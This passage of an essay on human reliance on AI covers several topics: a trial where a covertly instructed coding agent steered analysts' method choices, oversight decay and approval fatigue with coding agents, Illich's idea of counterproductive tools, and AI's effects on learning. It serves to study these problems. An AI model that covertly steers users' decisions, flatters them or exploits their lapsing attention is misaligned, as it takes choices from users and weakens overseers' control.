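There is a good case that accepting the agent's choice was reasonable. Both options were defensible, so a participant with no strong preference lost nothing by it, and many probably had no opinion when the agent made its suggestion. The agent also seems to have been useful. In a separate group of 11 analysts who worked without AI, about six of the 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with about three of the 50 (6%) done with the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The group without AI also took longer, at a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. However, these analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits.

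Being good at code doesn't make the agent a better judge of what a farming cooperative should care about. Lange lists this as one of the exceptions to deferring by default, because the question falls outside the domain in which the adviser has proved itself. The board's decision also mattered, even if each choice along the way seemed harmless. A cooperative that hires an analyst presumably expects somebody to consider whether yield per hectare or yield per dollar better suits its members.

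The case against going along with an agent is stronger when many people use the same one. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten human analysts studied the cooperative's data independently, some would probably reach different answers, and the board would learn that the result depended on how they measured productivity. If all ten went along with the same agent, they might agree, and the board could mistake their agreement for strong evidence. The researchers warn of such a false consensus, IT之家 reports.

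People influence one another in much the same way. Psychologists call it anchoring when the first figure or opinion people hear pulls their judgment towards it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents manipulated listing prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as much as it did undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it. A confident human colleague who spoke first might have swayed the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial just as much. The trial had no such colleague for comparison, so it shows that experts followed the AI agent, but not that they did so because it was a computer.

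The trial has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent might do less persistently. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and no real farmer stood to lose anything. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of data analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

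Even with these limits, the result counts against the view that experts reliably keep the important choices for themselves. It also suggests that Ellul was roughly right about how the person in charge behaves but wrong about the reason. He thought people would follow the method because a calculation had shown it to be best, and that computers could not make the decisions that no calculation settles. In the trial, people gave up most of those decisions even though no calculation required it.

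### What expertise protects against

Participants' research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI had no reliable effect on how far they followed the agent in the trial. However, the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Other studies suggest that expertise helps in some situations.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud as they used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they got less done. They knowingly gave up speed to stay in charge, which counts against the idea that people always take the most efficient route.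 Twenty people are too few to show how common this is.

The kind of expertise may matter. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomised experiment in which 976 managers worked on business strategy using a multi-agent system, an ordinary chatbot or no AI. Experienced managers produced better work with AI and did not become overconfident, but highly educated managers became more confident without producing better work. In medicine, skill has sometimes made no difference or even been associated with worse results. The Transmitter also mentions a study in which the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with computer assistance.

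These studies all concern work that can be wrong, so an expert who knows what a valid solution looks like has a chance of spotting an invalid one. In the trial, however, both the agent's suggestion and its opposite were fine, and an expert who checked either would have found no mistake. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for mistakes therefore leaves the agent's preferences in place.

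### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Usage data show how people supervise agents outside experiments. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

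One interpretation is that people approve each action while the agent is new to them, find that it usually works, and gradually stop checking. Anthropic prefers another interpretation, in which experienced users supervise more selectively and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires some attention.

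The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it looks. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but after switching to automatic approval, the same user has to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were watching less closely. Only a count of refusals and interruptions together would show whether people step in more often overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings may explain part of the change. People who disliked or distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which may also skew the comparison.

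Letting the agent work alone can also be sensible, since people have less reason to intervene when a system makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The approvals and interruptions don't show whether users caught the mistakes that remained.

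The agent affects which decisions people see, because users hear only about those for which it pauses. When Claude Code paused, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches, so it does hand over some judgment calls.

### Later figures on who decides

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) tried to count decisions directly in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

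Expert users delegated more than novices, with one instruction setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. At least 28% of sessions by people of intermediate or greater expertise ended in success that could be confirmed from the transcript, compared with 15% of novices' sessions. The language model that attributed decisions also rated users' expertise. If its ratings are sound, this favours the more optimistic reading of the February data, because the people who delegated the most work were not the ones who knew least about it.

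The trial makes the 70% harder to interpret. Suppose an agent recommends difference-in-differences, gives three good reasons, and the user replies, "Use difference-in-differences." A transcript could make this look like the user's decision, although the user might have chosen a different method if the agent had recommended it. Most of the trial's participants thought the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's, and a model reading their transcripts might have made a similar mistake. The figure shows that people usually settle what the agent will do, but it is much weaker evidence of where their preferences came from.

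People still seem to make some of the largest decisions. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents judge research ideas, cites METR's assessment of agents inside four leading AI laboratories. METR saw no sign that any of the four left its research agenda or budget to agents, although agents write much of the laboratories' code. This is the best evidence here against Ellul's claim, because these organisations have the most capable agents and strong commercial reasons to use them. But managers set agendas partly on the basis of analyses that their staff prepare with agents, and the trial shows how much can be settled in an analysis before anyone makes a recommendation.

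Elsewhere, people often delegate consequential tasks to AI. They did so in more than half of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). Three independent groups studied the conversations after Anthropic gave them access. People who delegate a task can still decide what to do with the result if they have time to look at it.

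Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. These employees can no longer realistically read everything, so whether they keep control depends on how well they choose what to look at.

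### Bainbridge and the supervisor's job

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which discussed factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators slow and unreliable, but leave those operators to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operators have to take over when something unusual happens and the work needs the most skill, although they have had little recent practice. The rest of the time, they watch a process that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

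Another of her ironies, closer to the trial, is that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information than the operator, the operator can't check them by repeating the work and can only judge whether each result looks acceptable. The cooperative's analysts had two acceptable options each time, so if they had checked this way, they would have approved whichever one the agent favoured.

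Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They point out that an agent's user has to both get work done and supervise the agent. Supervising involves following plans, tool use and intermediate results that appear faster than anyone can read them, and approving a long series of requests. In Anthropic's June data, a typical session had about four instructions, each of which set off around ten actions, so a user who approved every action would give about 40 approvals per session. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them.

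They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who seldom do the work themselves lose the skill and awareness they need to notice when an agent is doing it badly. The damage could then spread to the agents. Companies train AI systems partly on users' reactions, and a tired user may approve a plan because its summary reads smoothly. If the company counts that approval as success, training will favour smooth summaries, which lead the next user to supervise even more superficially.

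This position paper contains no measurements by Mitchell and colleagues, who rely on other people's studies and on developers' accounts of their own boredom. Their evidence for lapses of attention is the strongest because it draws on decades of work on automation. Their evidence for lost skill often concerns something slightly different. For example, one study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with help from a language model, but those people weren't supervising an agent. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". Their closest evidence is that users prefer and trust flattering models, which gives companies a reason to train models to flatter.

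They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's February data suggest that people do adapt in one sense, because they change how they supervise, but this doesn't show whether they supervise well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated.

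The two sides partly agree on remedies. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it, by limiting what an agent may do without permission and letting people review related actions together.

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

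Researchers have tested ways to keep people thinking when an AI advises them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately got the suggestion with an explanation. They tended to dislike the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Tao and colleagues' students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to write down a reason, which is further evidence that a little extra work can help.

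MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, reports that Renee Gosline found that well-placed friction improves outcomes with little loss of efficiency. John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group tasks and involve a person at the start and end of each group. This grouping helps with approval fatigue, but the agent may have made several judgment calls by the end of a group, so it would have to report them.

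Buçinca's and Tao's experiments used suggestions that could be wrong, so it isn't clear how well their remedies would work where every option is defensible. In the trial, participants who had already taken a side kept to it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas participants overall went against the agent on only 14% of decisions. Writing down a preference before consulting the agent might therefore help people defer to it less, though people who take a side early may simply be more stubborn. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the user's view first or give the strongest argument for each option. Turner suggests instructing the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial did not test these proposals.

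Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. This would help decide between the two readings of Anthropic's usage data, since experienced users who are paying attention should catch at least as many errors as new users do. It would not detect a supervisor who accepts every defensible suggestion. To detect that, an organisation would have to repeat the coin flip with its own staff, presumably with their consent, and count how many of their decisions changed depending on which side the agent took.

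## What did Illich mean by tools that defeat their own purpose?

The coding agent in the farming trial seems to have been useful to the analysts who worked with it. Ivan Illich would not have objected to that, because his argument starts from tools that work. He thought the trouble came later, when a successful tool grew so large or fast that it began to deprive people of what they wanted from it.

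### Two watersheds

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich uses "tool" for anything people have rationally designed for a purpose. Brooms, syringes and power stations are tools, and so are school curricula, marriage laws and the organisations that produce "knowledge" or "decisions". The word covers nearly as much as Ellul's technique. But Ellul thought nobody could separate the bad parts of technique from the good, while Illich wanted communities to judge their tools and set limits on them.

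Medicine is his main example. It passed its first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a recognised disease began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a trained doctor. Many of the new remedies were cheap and simple, such as quinine, aspirin and clean water. Over the following decades, each advance brought less improvement. Medicine passed its second watershed in the mid-1950s, after which, Illich thought, more medicine meant more suffering for more people. He mentions drug-resistant microbes and patients whom machines kept alive for a few more months. He adds that readers can follow the argument without accepting his exact dates.

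On a graph of total benefit against the size of the medical system, the second watershed is the top of the curve. A system just past the top is still far better than no system, even though its latest additions do harm. Illich often writes as if crossing the second watershed made the whole institution harmful, which doesn't follow.

Illich thought a society could turn back, and he took China's "barefoot doctors" as proof that a major institution can change direction suddenly. China had decided that its medical colleges served only a minority in the cities, and it reported training a million of these part-time health workers, who kept their ordinary jobs. Illich wondered whether the change would last, and China largely abandoned the scheme in the 1980s.

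Illich called a tool that stays within its limits *convivial*. Anyone can easily use such a tool, as often or as seldom as they like, for their own purposes. They need no certificate, they don't stop others from using it, and nobody obliges them to use it. The telephone was one of his examples, since anyone with a coin could call whomever they chose and no official could decide what they said. An airline pilot, by contrast, had become "a mere operator" who followed data that a computer had digested. Conviviality therefore does not depend on how advanced the technology is. A convivial society could also keep some tools that failed the test, including some fast trains, some schools and even television, as long as they did not crowd out everything else.

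### Radical monopoly

Illich calls it a radical monopoly when one kind of product takes over how a need is met and shuts out what people could do for themselves. In an ordinary commercial monopoly, Coca-Cola might be the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, but a thirsty person could still drink water. Cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles, where the distances and the roads made it nearly impossible to get around on foot or by bicycle. This did not depend on Ford's share of the car market, so breaking Ford into competing firms would not have made walking any easier.

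People can be forced to use an industrial product even when no law requires it. In parts of South America, schools and public offices began to turn away people without shoes, although many had always gone barefoot or worn sandals made by local craftsmen. In Massachusetts, the share of one-family homes built by their owners fell from 32% in 1945 to 11% in 1970. Tools and materials for amateur builders improved over that period, but building codes, unions and mortgage rules made it harder for them to build.

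Individual choice doesn't undo a radical monopoly. Illich observed that many more people oppose cars than oppose driving them. Each driver correctly thinks that one more car makes no difference. Laboratories in a race are in a similar position, because each gains by continuing, whatever its rival does.

### The car that averages five miles an hour

In his best-known calculation, from *Energy and Equity* (1973), Illich wrote that the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car and travelled 7,500 miles in it. That works out at 4.7 miles an hour, little faster than a brisk walk.

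The 1,600 hours include driving, sitting in traffic and looking for somewhere to park. They also include the hours the man works to pay for the car, its fuel and insurance, and the tolls, taxes and fines. Illich left out time in garages, traffic courts and hospitals, so he evidently considered the figure cautious. But he gave no source for it and did not say how many of the hours went on driving and how many on earning. The result depends heavily on that division:

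effective speed = miles ÷ (hours with the car + yearly cost ÷ hourly pay).

Suppose the man spends 400 hours a year driving and parking, an invented but reasonable figure for 7,500 miles. He must then work the other 1,200 hours, or 60% of a 2,000-hour working year, to pay for the car. That is hard to believe, and it doesn't fit Illich's own estimate in *Tools for Conviviality* that transport of every kind took 23% of American spending. That share of 2,000 hours is only 460.

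| Assumption | Hours with the car | Hours earning its cost | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ignored | 400 | 0 | 18.8 mph |
| Car takes 23% of average pay | 400 | 460 | 8.7 mph |
| Same car, half the pay | 400 | 920 | 5.7 mph |
| Illich's total | 400 | 1,200 | 4.7 mph |

Illich's total therefore looks much too high for someone on average pay, though less so for someone on low pay. His point still partly holds after the correction, because at 8.7 miles an hour the average driver is slightly slower than a cyclist, who Illich says travels at three or four times walking speed. Two people who split the cost and made every journey together would each average about 12 miles an hour.

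Low speed alone does not show that cars defeat their purpose. By Illich's figures, people in countries without a transport industry spent 3–8% of their time getting about. If that means waking time, and they walk at three and a half miles an hour, they cover about 600 to 1,600 miles a year. A driver goes much further, but this benefits him only if he wanted to go further, rather than having to because homes, jobs and shops had moved apart to suit cars. Illich believed that he had to, and that vehicles had created more distance than they helped to bridge. A researcher could test this by comparing how many hours people need to reach work, a shop and a doctor in places with slow and fast transport, including the time spent earning the money for travel.

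Later research on travel time partly supports Illich. From the 1970s on, the transport analyst Yacov Zahavi and others found that people in very different cities spend roughly the same time travelling, a little over an hour a day on average. Faster vehicles then mostly let people travel farther and save them little time, much as Illich thought. But he also predicted that the time a society spends on transport would grow in proportion to the speed of its fastest public vehicle. A roughly constant hour a day counts against that, unless the hours people work to pay for their travel have grown enough to make up the difference.

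This is the most testable argument any of the critics made. It uses one unit, hours, to measure both what people put into a tool and what they hope to save with it. Illich also thought there was a threshold, with traffic starting to take up more of people's time once some vehicle exceeded 15 miles an hour. Anyone can change his assumptions and recalculate, and doing so here showed that he exaggerated. There is no similar way to test Ellul's claim that technique drives all social change.

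### Three harms

In *Medical Nemesis* (1975), Illich named the general pattern counterproductivity, which occurs when the use of an institution takes away from society the thing the institution was designed to provide. Traffic, for example, is counterproductive when it leaves people less able to get where they need to go. Illich distinguished this from costs that economists already recognised, such as a driver getting less for each extra dollar spent on travel, or exhaust making the neighbours ill.

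A tool can defeat its own purpose in three ways, which Illich tended not to separate. The simplest is that the tool fails to do what it was made for. A hospital exists to make people well, but Illich cited evidence that one in five patients admitted to a typical research hospital developed an illness because of their treatment there. About one in thirty of these illnesses was fatal. He called such harm clinical iatrogenesis, from the Greek word for physician.

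A tool can also destroy people's ability to do without it. Illich thought old people in the United States had learned to treat ageing as a disease and had become less able to look after themselves as spending on their care rose. He also believed medicine had weakened people's ability to bear pain and face death.

A tool can also remove the alternatives, so that people keep the ability but can't use it. People who had always treated their own ailments now needed a prescription for the old remedies. Habitual cyclists found too much traffic on the road to ride.

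Each of these harms can occur without the others. A daughter may know how to nurse her dying father, and the local hospital may be excellent, but if her employer won't give her leave, he will die in the hospital. Neither better hygiene on the ward nor a course in nursing would help her.

### How the medical claims have fared

Illich got much of the history right. He wrote that nearly 90% of the fall in children's deaths from scarlet fever, diphtheria, whooping cough and measles between 1860 and 1965 came before antibiotics and widespread immunisation. Evans, a family doctor in Wales, agrees in *Ivan Illich's Medical Nemesis at 50* (2024) that sanitation and nutrition deserve most of the credit for the decline in fatal infections. But in Social Science Space's *Pandemic Nemesis* (2024), the sociologist Robert Dingwall reports an objection that Illich's sources counted only clinical work as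 medicine, although doctors had worked with engineers on many of the improvements. Illich admitted that doctors were often the first to see the value of such measures, but he refused to count soap or vaccination needles as medical equipment. His claim that medicine achieved little therefore depends partly on his narrow definition of medicine.

He did much worse on treatment. He wrote that half of breast-cancer patients survived five years whatever their doctors did, and that for most Americans with high blood pressure, the risks of the drugs far outweighed any proven benefit. Large trials have since shown that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes. The American death rate from breast cancer has fallen by more than 40% since the late 1980s, partly because of better drugs. Evans calls these remarks "frankly dangerous", since a patient who believed them might refuse a treatment that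 works.

The warnings about harm have lasted better. Evans credits Illich with foresight about resistant bacteria and says that few doctors would now object to taking patients off drugs they don't need. However, this success counts against Illich's claim that medicine could not cure the harm it caused and that attempts to do so would only make things worse. As Social Science Space points out, much of his evidence of harm came from doctors worried about quality and safety, so the profession was already finding its own mistakes.

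Illich was wrong that medicine had passed its second watershed by 1955, if we judge by length of life. Dingwall writes that it now seems accepted that medicine has lengthened lives since 1950, though modestly compared with the gains of the previous century. A modest gain fits a curve that is flattening, but Illich said the curve had turned down. He could answer that longer lives may contain more suffering. But he also wrote that society can have no quantitative standard for adding up the loneliness, illusion and prolonged pain that medicine causes, so nobody can tell whether he was right by that measure.

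His forecast about food also failed. He claimed in 1973 that feeding the hungry guaranteed worse starvation by 1985. By then the world had more food per person than when he wrote, though Ethiopia did suffer a terrible famine in those years, in which war played a large part.

### Thresholds, profits and nostalgia

*Political Nemesis*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine Reason, asked, "But how much is too much? And who should decide?" Illich's answer was that research can find roughly where a tool begins to do harm, and that each community should then choose its own limit politically. This is a sensible way to set a speed limit, which always involves judging what people will put up with, but it is less useful to a researcher. Illich never derived his limit of 15 miles an hour from data, and later in the same essay he praised a transport system with a top speed of 25. He offered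 only a date for medicine, and neither a date nor a figure for schools.

Critics on the left complained instead that Illich neglected who gains. In *Tools for Conviviality* he mentions people who objected to doctors' incomes, or who wanted research on sickle-cell anaemia because it affected Black Americans, and says they were attacking only the symptoms. He thought some tools were destructive whoever owned them. In his defence, *Energy and Equity* is largely about who gains. It points out that 1.5% of Americans flew four-fifths of the miles travelled to conventions and resorts, and that a few car owners in Bombay held up thousands of cyclists. Illich denied that a change of owner would help, because passengers on free public trains would be just as dependent on them. But someone who can't afford a doctor has little reason to worry about being too dependent on doctors, and may benefit a great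 deal from a fairer share of an imperfect service.

The charge of nostalgia is the weakest of the objections when applied to Illich's view of machines. In a close reading of the book, *Tools for Conviviality* (2023), the philosopher Carl Mitcham says Illich was neither a pre-industrial romantic nor a purist. Illich admired ball bearings, approved of power drills and X-ray equipment, and expected convivial tools to be far more efficient than primitive ones. The charge is stronger when applied to his view of suffering, because he thought traditional cultures had given pain a meaning and taught people an art of bearing it. Evans, who has spent a career treating patients with intractable pain, struggles with this "romantic viewpoint". Illich also complained that "defectives" were surviving in increasing numbers. C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich*, an otherwise sympathetic analysis from an anarchist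 think tank, calls his critique of health care at times "problematic — or even eugenicist".

### Is a chatbot convivial?

A chatbot does well on most of Illich's tests. It is easy to use, requires no certificate and is available whenever the user wants it, though it fails if an employer makes its use compulsory. Unlike a telephone company, the company behind a chatbot also supplies half of the conversation. Illich wrote that industrial tools let their designers determine other people's meanings and expectations. The analysts in the farming trial mostly believed the recommendation was their own, although hidden instructions to the agent had determined much of the analysis. Users could therefore mistake such a tool for a convivial one.

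*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that AI can be convivial as a specialised tool that helps people solve problems, but not as an agent that makes decisions for them. Illich did say that people need tools to work with rather than tools that work for them. But his definition of conviviality depends on who can use a tool and for whose purposes. By that standard, a specialised program that only licensed radiologists may use could be less convivial than an agent that helps a shopkeeper with her accounts. The argument needs evidence about what happens to the users of each, beyond the distinction between tools and agents.

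### What the harms would look like in AI

AI meant to save time would defeat its purpose if it took up more time than it saved. Suppose an office worker saves 30 minutes by having a chatbot write a report, but the report is longer than it needs to be and each of ten colleagues spends an extra five minutes reading it. The colleagues lose 50 minutes between them, so the office loses 20 minutes overall. A survey of only the writers would show time saved. As with the car, the result depends on which hours are counted, and a fair total would include the time people spend checking the AI's work and dealing with what other people's AI has sent them.

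*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) applies Illich's idea to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. In its experiments, an invisible filter censored a group's messages more often than an identical visible one did. The paper suggests that hidden censorship disturbed the group, which then produced more of the content that triggered the filter. If that is right, the experiments measured a remedy worsening the problem it was meant to solve. The paper also matches its results to the rest of Illich's scheme, including the cultural harm he considered worst. This part relies on analogy, and a resemblance to Illich's theory is not evidence that people have lost any capacity.

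The alternatives would disappear if, for example, a bank closed its branches and telephone lines and left customers with a chatbot. Customers who could explain their problem to a clerk would no longer have one to talk to. Competition between AI companies wouldn't necessarily help, because banks could replace their clerks with chatbots however many companies sold them.

*Normativity and Productivism* (2026) expects something similar from AI tools that translate sign language. It considers a radical monopoly "very likely" because the tools substitute for human interpreters, and warns that they might leave deaf people more excluded than before. The danger is real, but many substitutes leave the original in use, as microwave ovens have left ordinary ones. To show that a radical monopoly exists, someone would have to count the hospitals and courts that stopped booking human interpreters after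 buying the software, and find out whether deaf people who asked for an interpreter could still get one.

In some places, AI would have hardly any human service to displace. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (Calvo and Peters, 2025) discusses dementia care in Britain, where nearly a million people have the condition. One promising kind of support needs a case officer for every 40 patients, or about 25,000 in all, and Calvo and Peters think the country could neither afford nor recruit that many. An AI that gave some of this help would add to what families have now, but they worry that it might discourage relatives and nurses from talking to one another. They know of no measure of conviviality in Illich's sense, so they suggest starting with psychologists' questionnaires on whether people feel capable, connected to others and willing in what they do. They admit that these record individuals'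 feelings and can miss damage to a family as a whole.

Loss of ability is the hardest of these harms to notice, because it shows only when the tool is missing. A manager who has written every difficult letter with AI for five years may no longer be able to write one alone. Nobody could tell this from her letters, and she might not find out herself until the AI was unavailable.

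## Does AI weaken the abilities it is meant to serve?

To measure a loss of ability, researchers need people who have to work without AI. Mathematics courses have many such people, because students can use a chatbot when they practise at home but not in supervised exams.

### Word problems and graph problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics program with more than four million students a year. The records cover 3.2 million learning interactions but don't show who used a chatbot, so the paper compares two kinds of problem. A student can copy a word problem into ChatGPT and paste the answer back within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to hand over to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. A weaker intake of students or a change in the program should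 have affected both kinds.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, college students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems. By the eleventh quarter, that relative time had fallen by 26.9% (95% confidence interval 19% to 34%). The fall was 31.3% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders, who are about ten. College and high-school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems before ChatGPT, so the fall did not continue an older trend. The 26.9% is for the end of the period; when Rismanchian and colleagues assumed a single drop that then stayed constant, they estimated 10% for college students.

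They tested the effect of supervision on a separate set of 12.2 million response times from a mathematics placement exam for new college students. By the end of the period, students who took the exam unsupervised were spending 11.6% less time on word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students showed no change. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, the supervised students would have been quicker too. However, the comparison covers only time spent answering exam questions, not time spent studying, which nobody supervised.

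To find out whether students also knew less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at the one exam question in thirty that the program picks regardless of how the student is doing. When students were supervised, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% fall would lower the share of students answering correctly from 60% to about 53%.

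This result is much less certain than the one about study time. It is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. In the same example, between 59% and 46% of students would answer correctly. If we assume a single drop here as well, the estimate is an 18% fall, and the interval just includes no change.

The finding is more believable because the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% on the unsupervised exams. Using a chatbot at home would explain why students did worse on word problems in an exam room but better at home. It is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would have both effects.

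Rismanchian and colleagues, four of whom work for the company that owns ALEKS, acknowledge that the study records and the exam records come from different groups of students, so they cannot link any one student's chatbot use to a wrong answer on the exam. The program itself may also have added to the loss. New college students usually take the exam at home, practise what they seem not to know, and then take it again. A student who used a chatbot on the first attempt would look competent and might never get the practice.

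### Chatbots that help and chatbots that answer

An experiment can test whether using a chatbot leads to wrong answers, because the researchers decide who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with roughly a thousand high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version designed to guide them without giving away the answer, and some without AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the results. In practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guided version scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the guided version scored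 about the same as those who had practised without AI.

The safeguards prevented the harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice scores showed no measurable gain in the exam. Practice scores were a poor guide to how much either chatbot helped students learn.

Other experiments had similar results. Rismanchian and colleagues cite three by Liu and colleagues, in which AI raised people's scores in mathematics and reading, but the same people persisted less and did worse when they later worked alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. It reports that people asked more often when asking cost less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the others to begin with.

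AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no hints. The ChatGPT group also improved more than people who got hints from human tutors, though that difference could be due to chance. In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported that physics students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-run class on the same material, and in less time. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged students that was not allowed to give answers and asked about strategy instead. It seems to have helped the students plan and monitor their own work.

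These results depend greatly on what the AI replaces. Many students have no help at home, so hints are an improvement for them. But a finished answer replaces the student's own attempt, which was the reason for setting the problem.

Even if a school chooses a tutor that withholds answers, it can't easily keep students from getting them from a chatbot. ALEKS added no AI tutor of its own during the years of the study, but if Rismanchian and colleagues are right, its students took their word problems to outside chatbots.

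### Programmers who learned a new library

Adults learning on the job also have to produce something, so finishing sooner is worth more to them than to students. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

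The group with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The score gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone.

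Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
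| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, and the other twelve averaged 33%. Judging by the overall gap, people without AI averaged roughly 67%, so those who used the assistant to understand the library seem to have learned just as much. The people who relied on it to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how they worked, so those curious enough to ask for explanations might have done well anyway.

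The experiment doesn't prove the broad claim that AI makes people slower and dumber, which the programmer Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. Participants received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so we don't know what either group remembered a month later, or whether the AI group would have caught up by using Trio every day. The assistant was an ordinary chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, since writing a question for a chatbot at least makes them think about the problem.

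There is little evidence on heavy AI users over several years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this link did not appear among people on the rosters of two major contests. Among newcomers who reached one of those contests, the university championship ICPC, those whose practice had shifted more towards AI tended to do better in tests without it.

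The paper's explanation is that contests without AI admit people who learn from AI and exclude those who let it do their practice for them. If so, the same tool weakens some heavy users and strengthens others. Talent or good coaching could also explain the difference, and signs of AI use in someone's records are weaker evidence than seeing that person use it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

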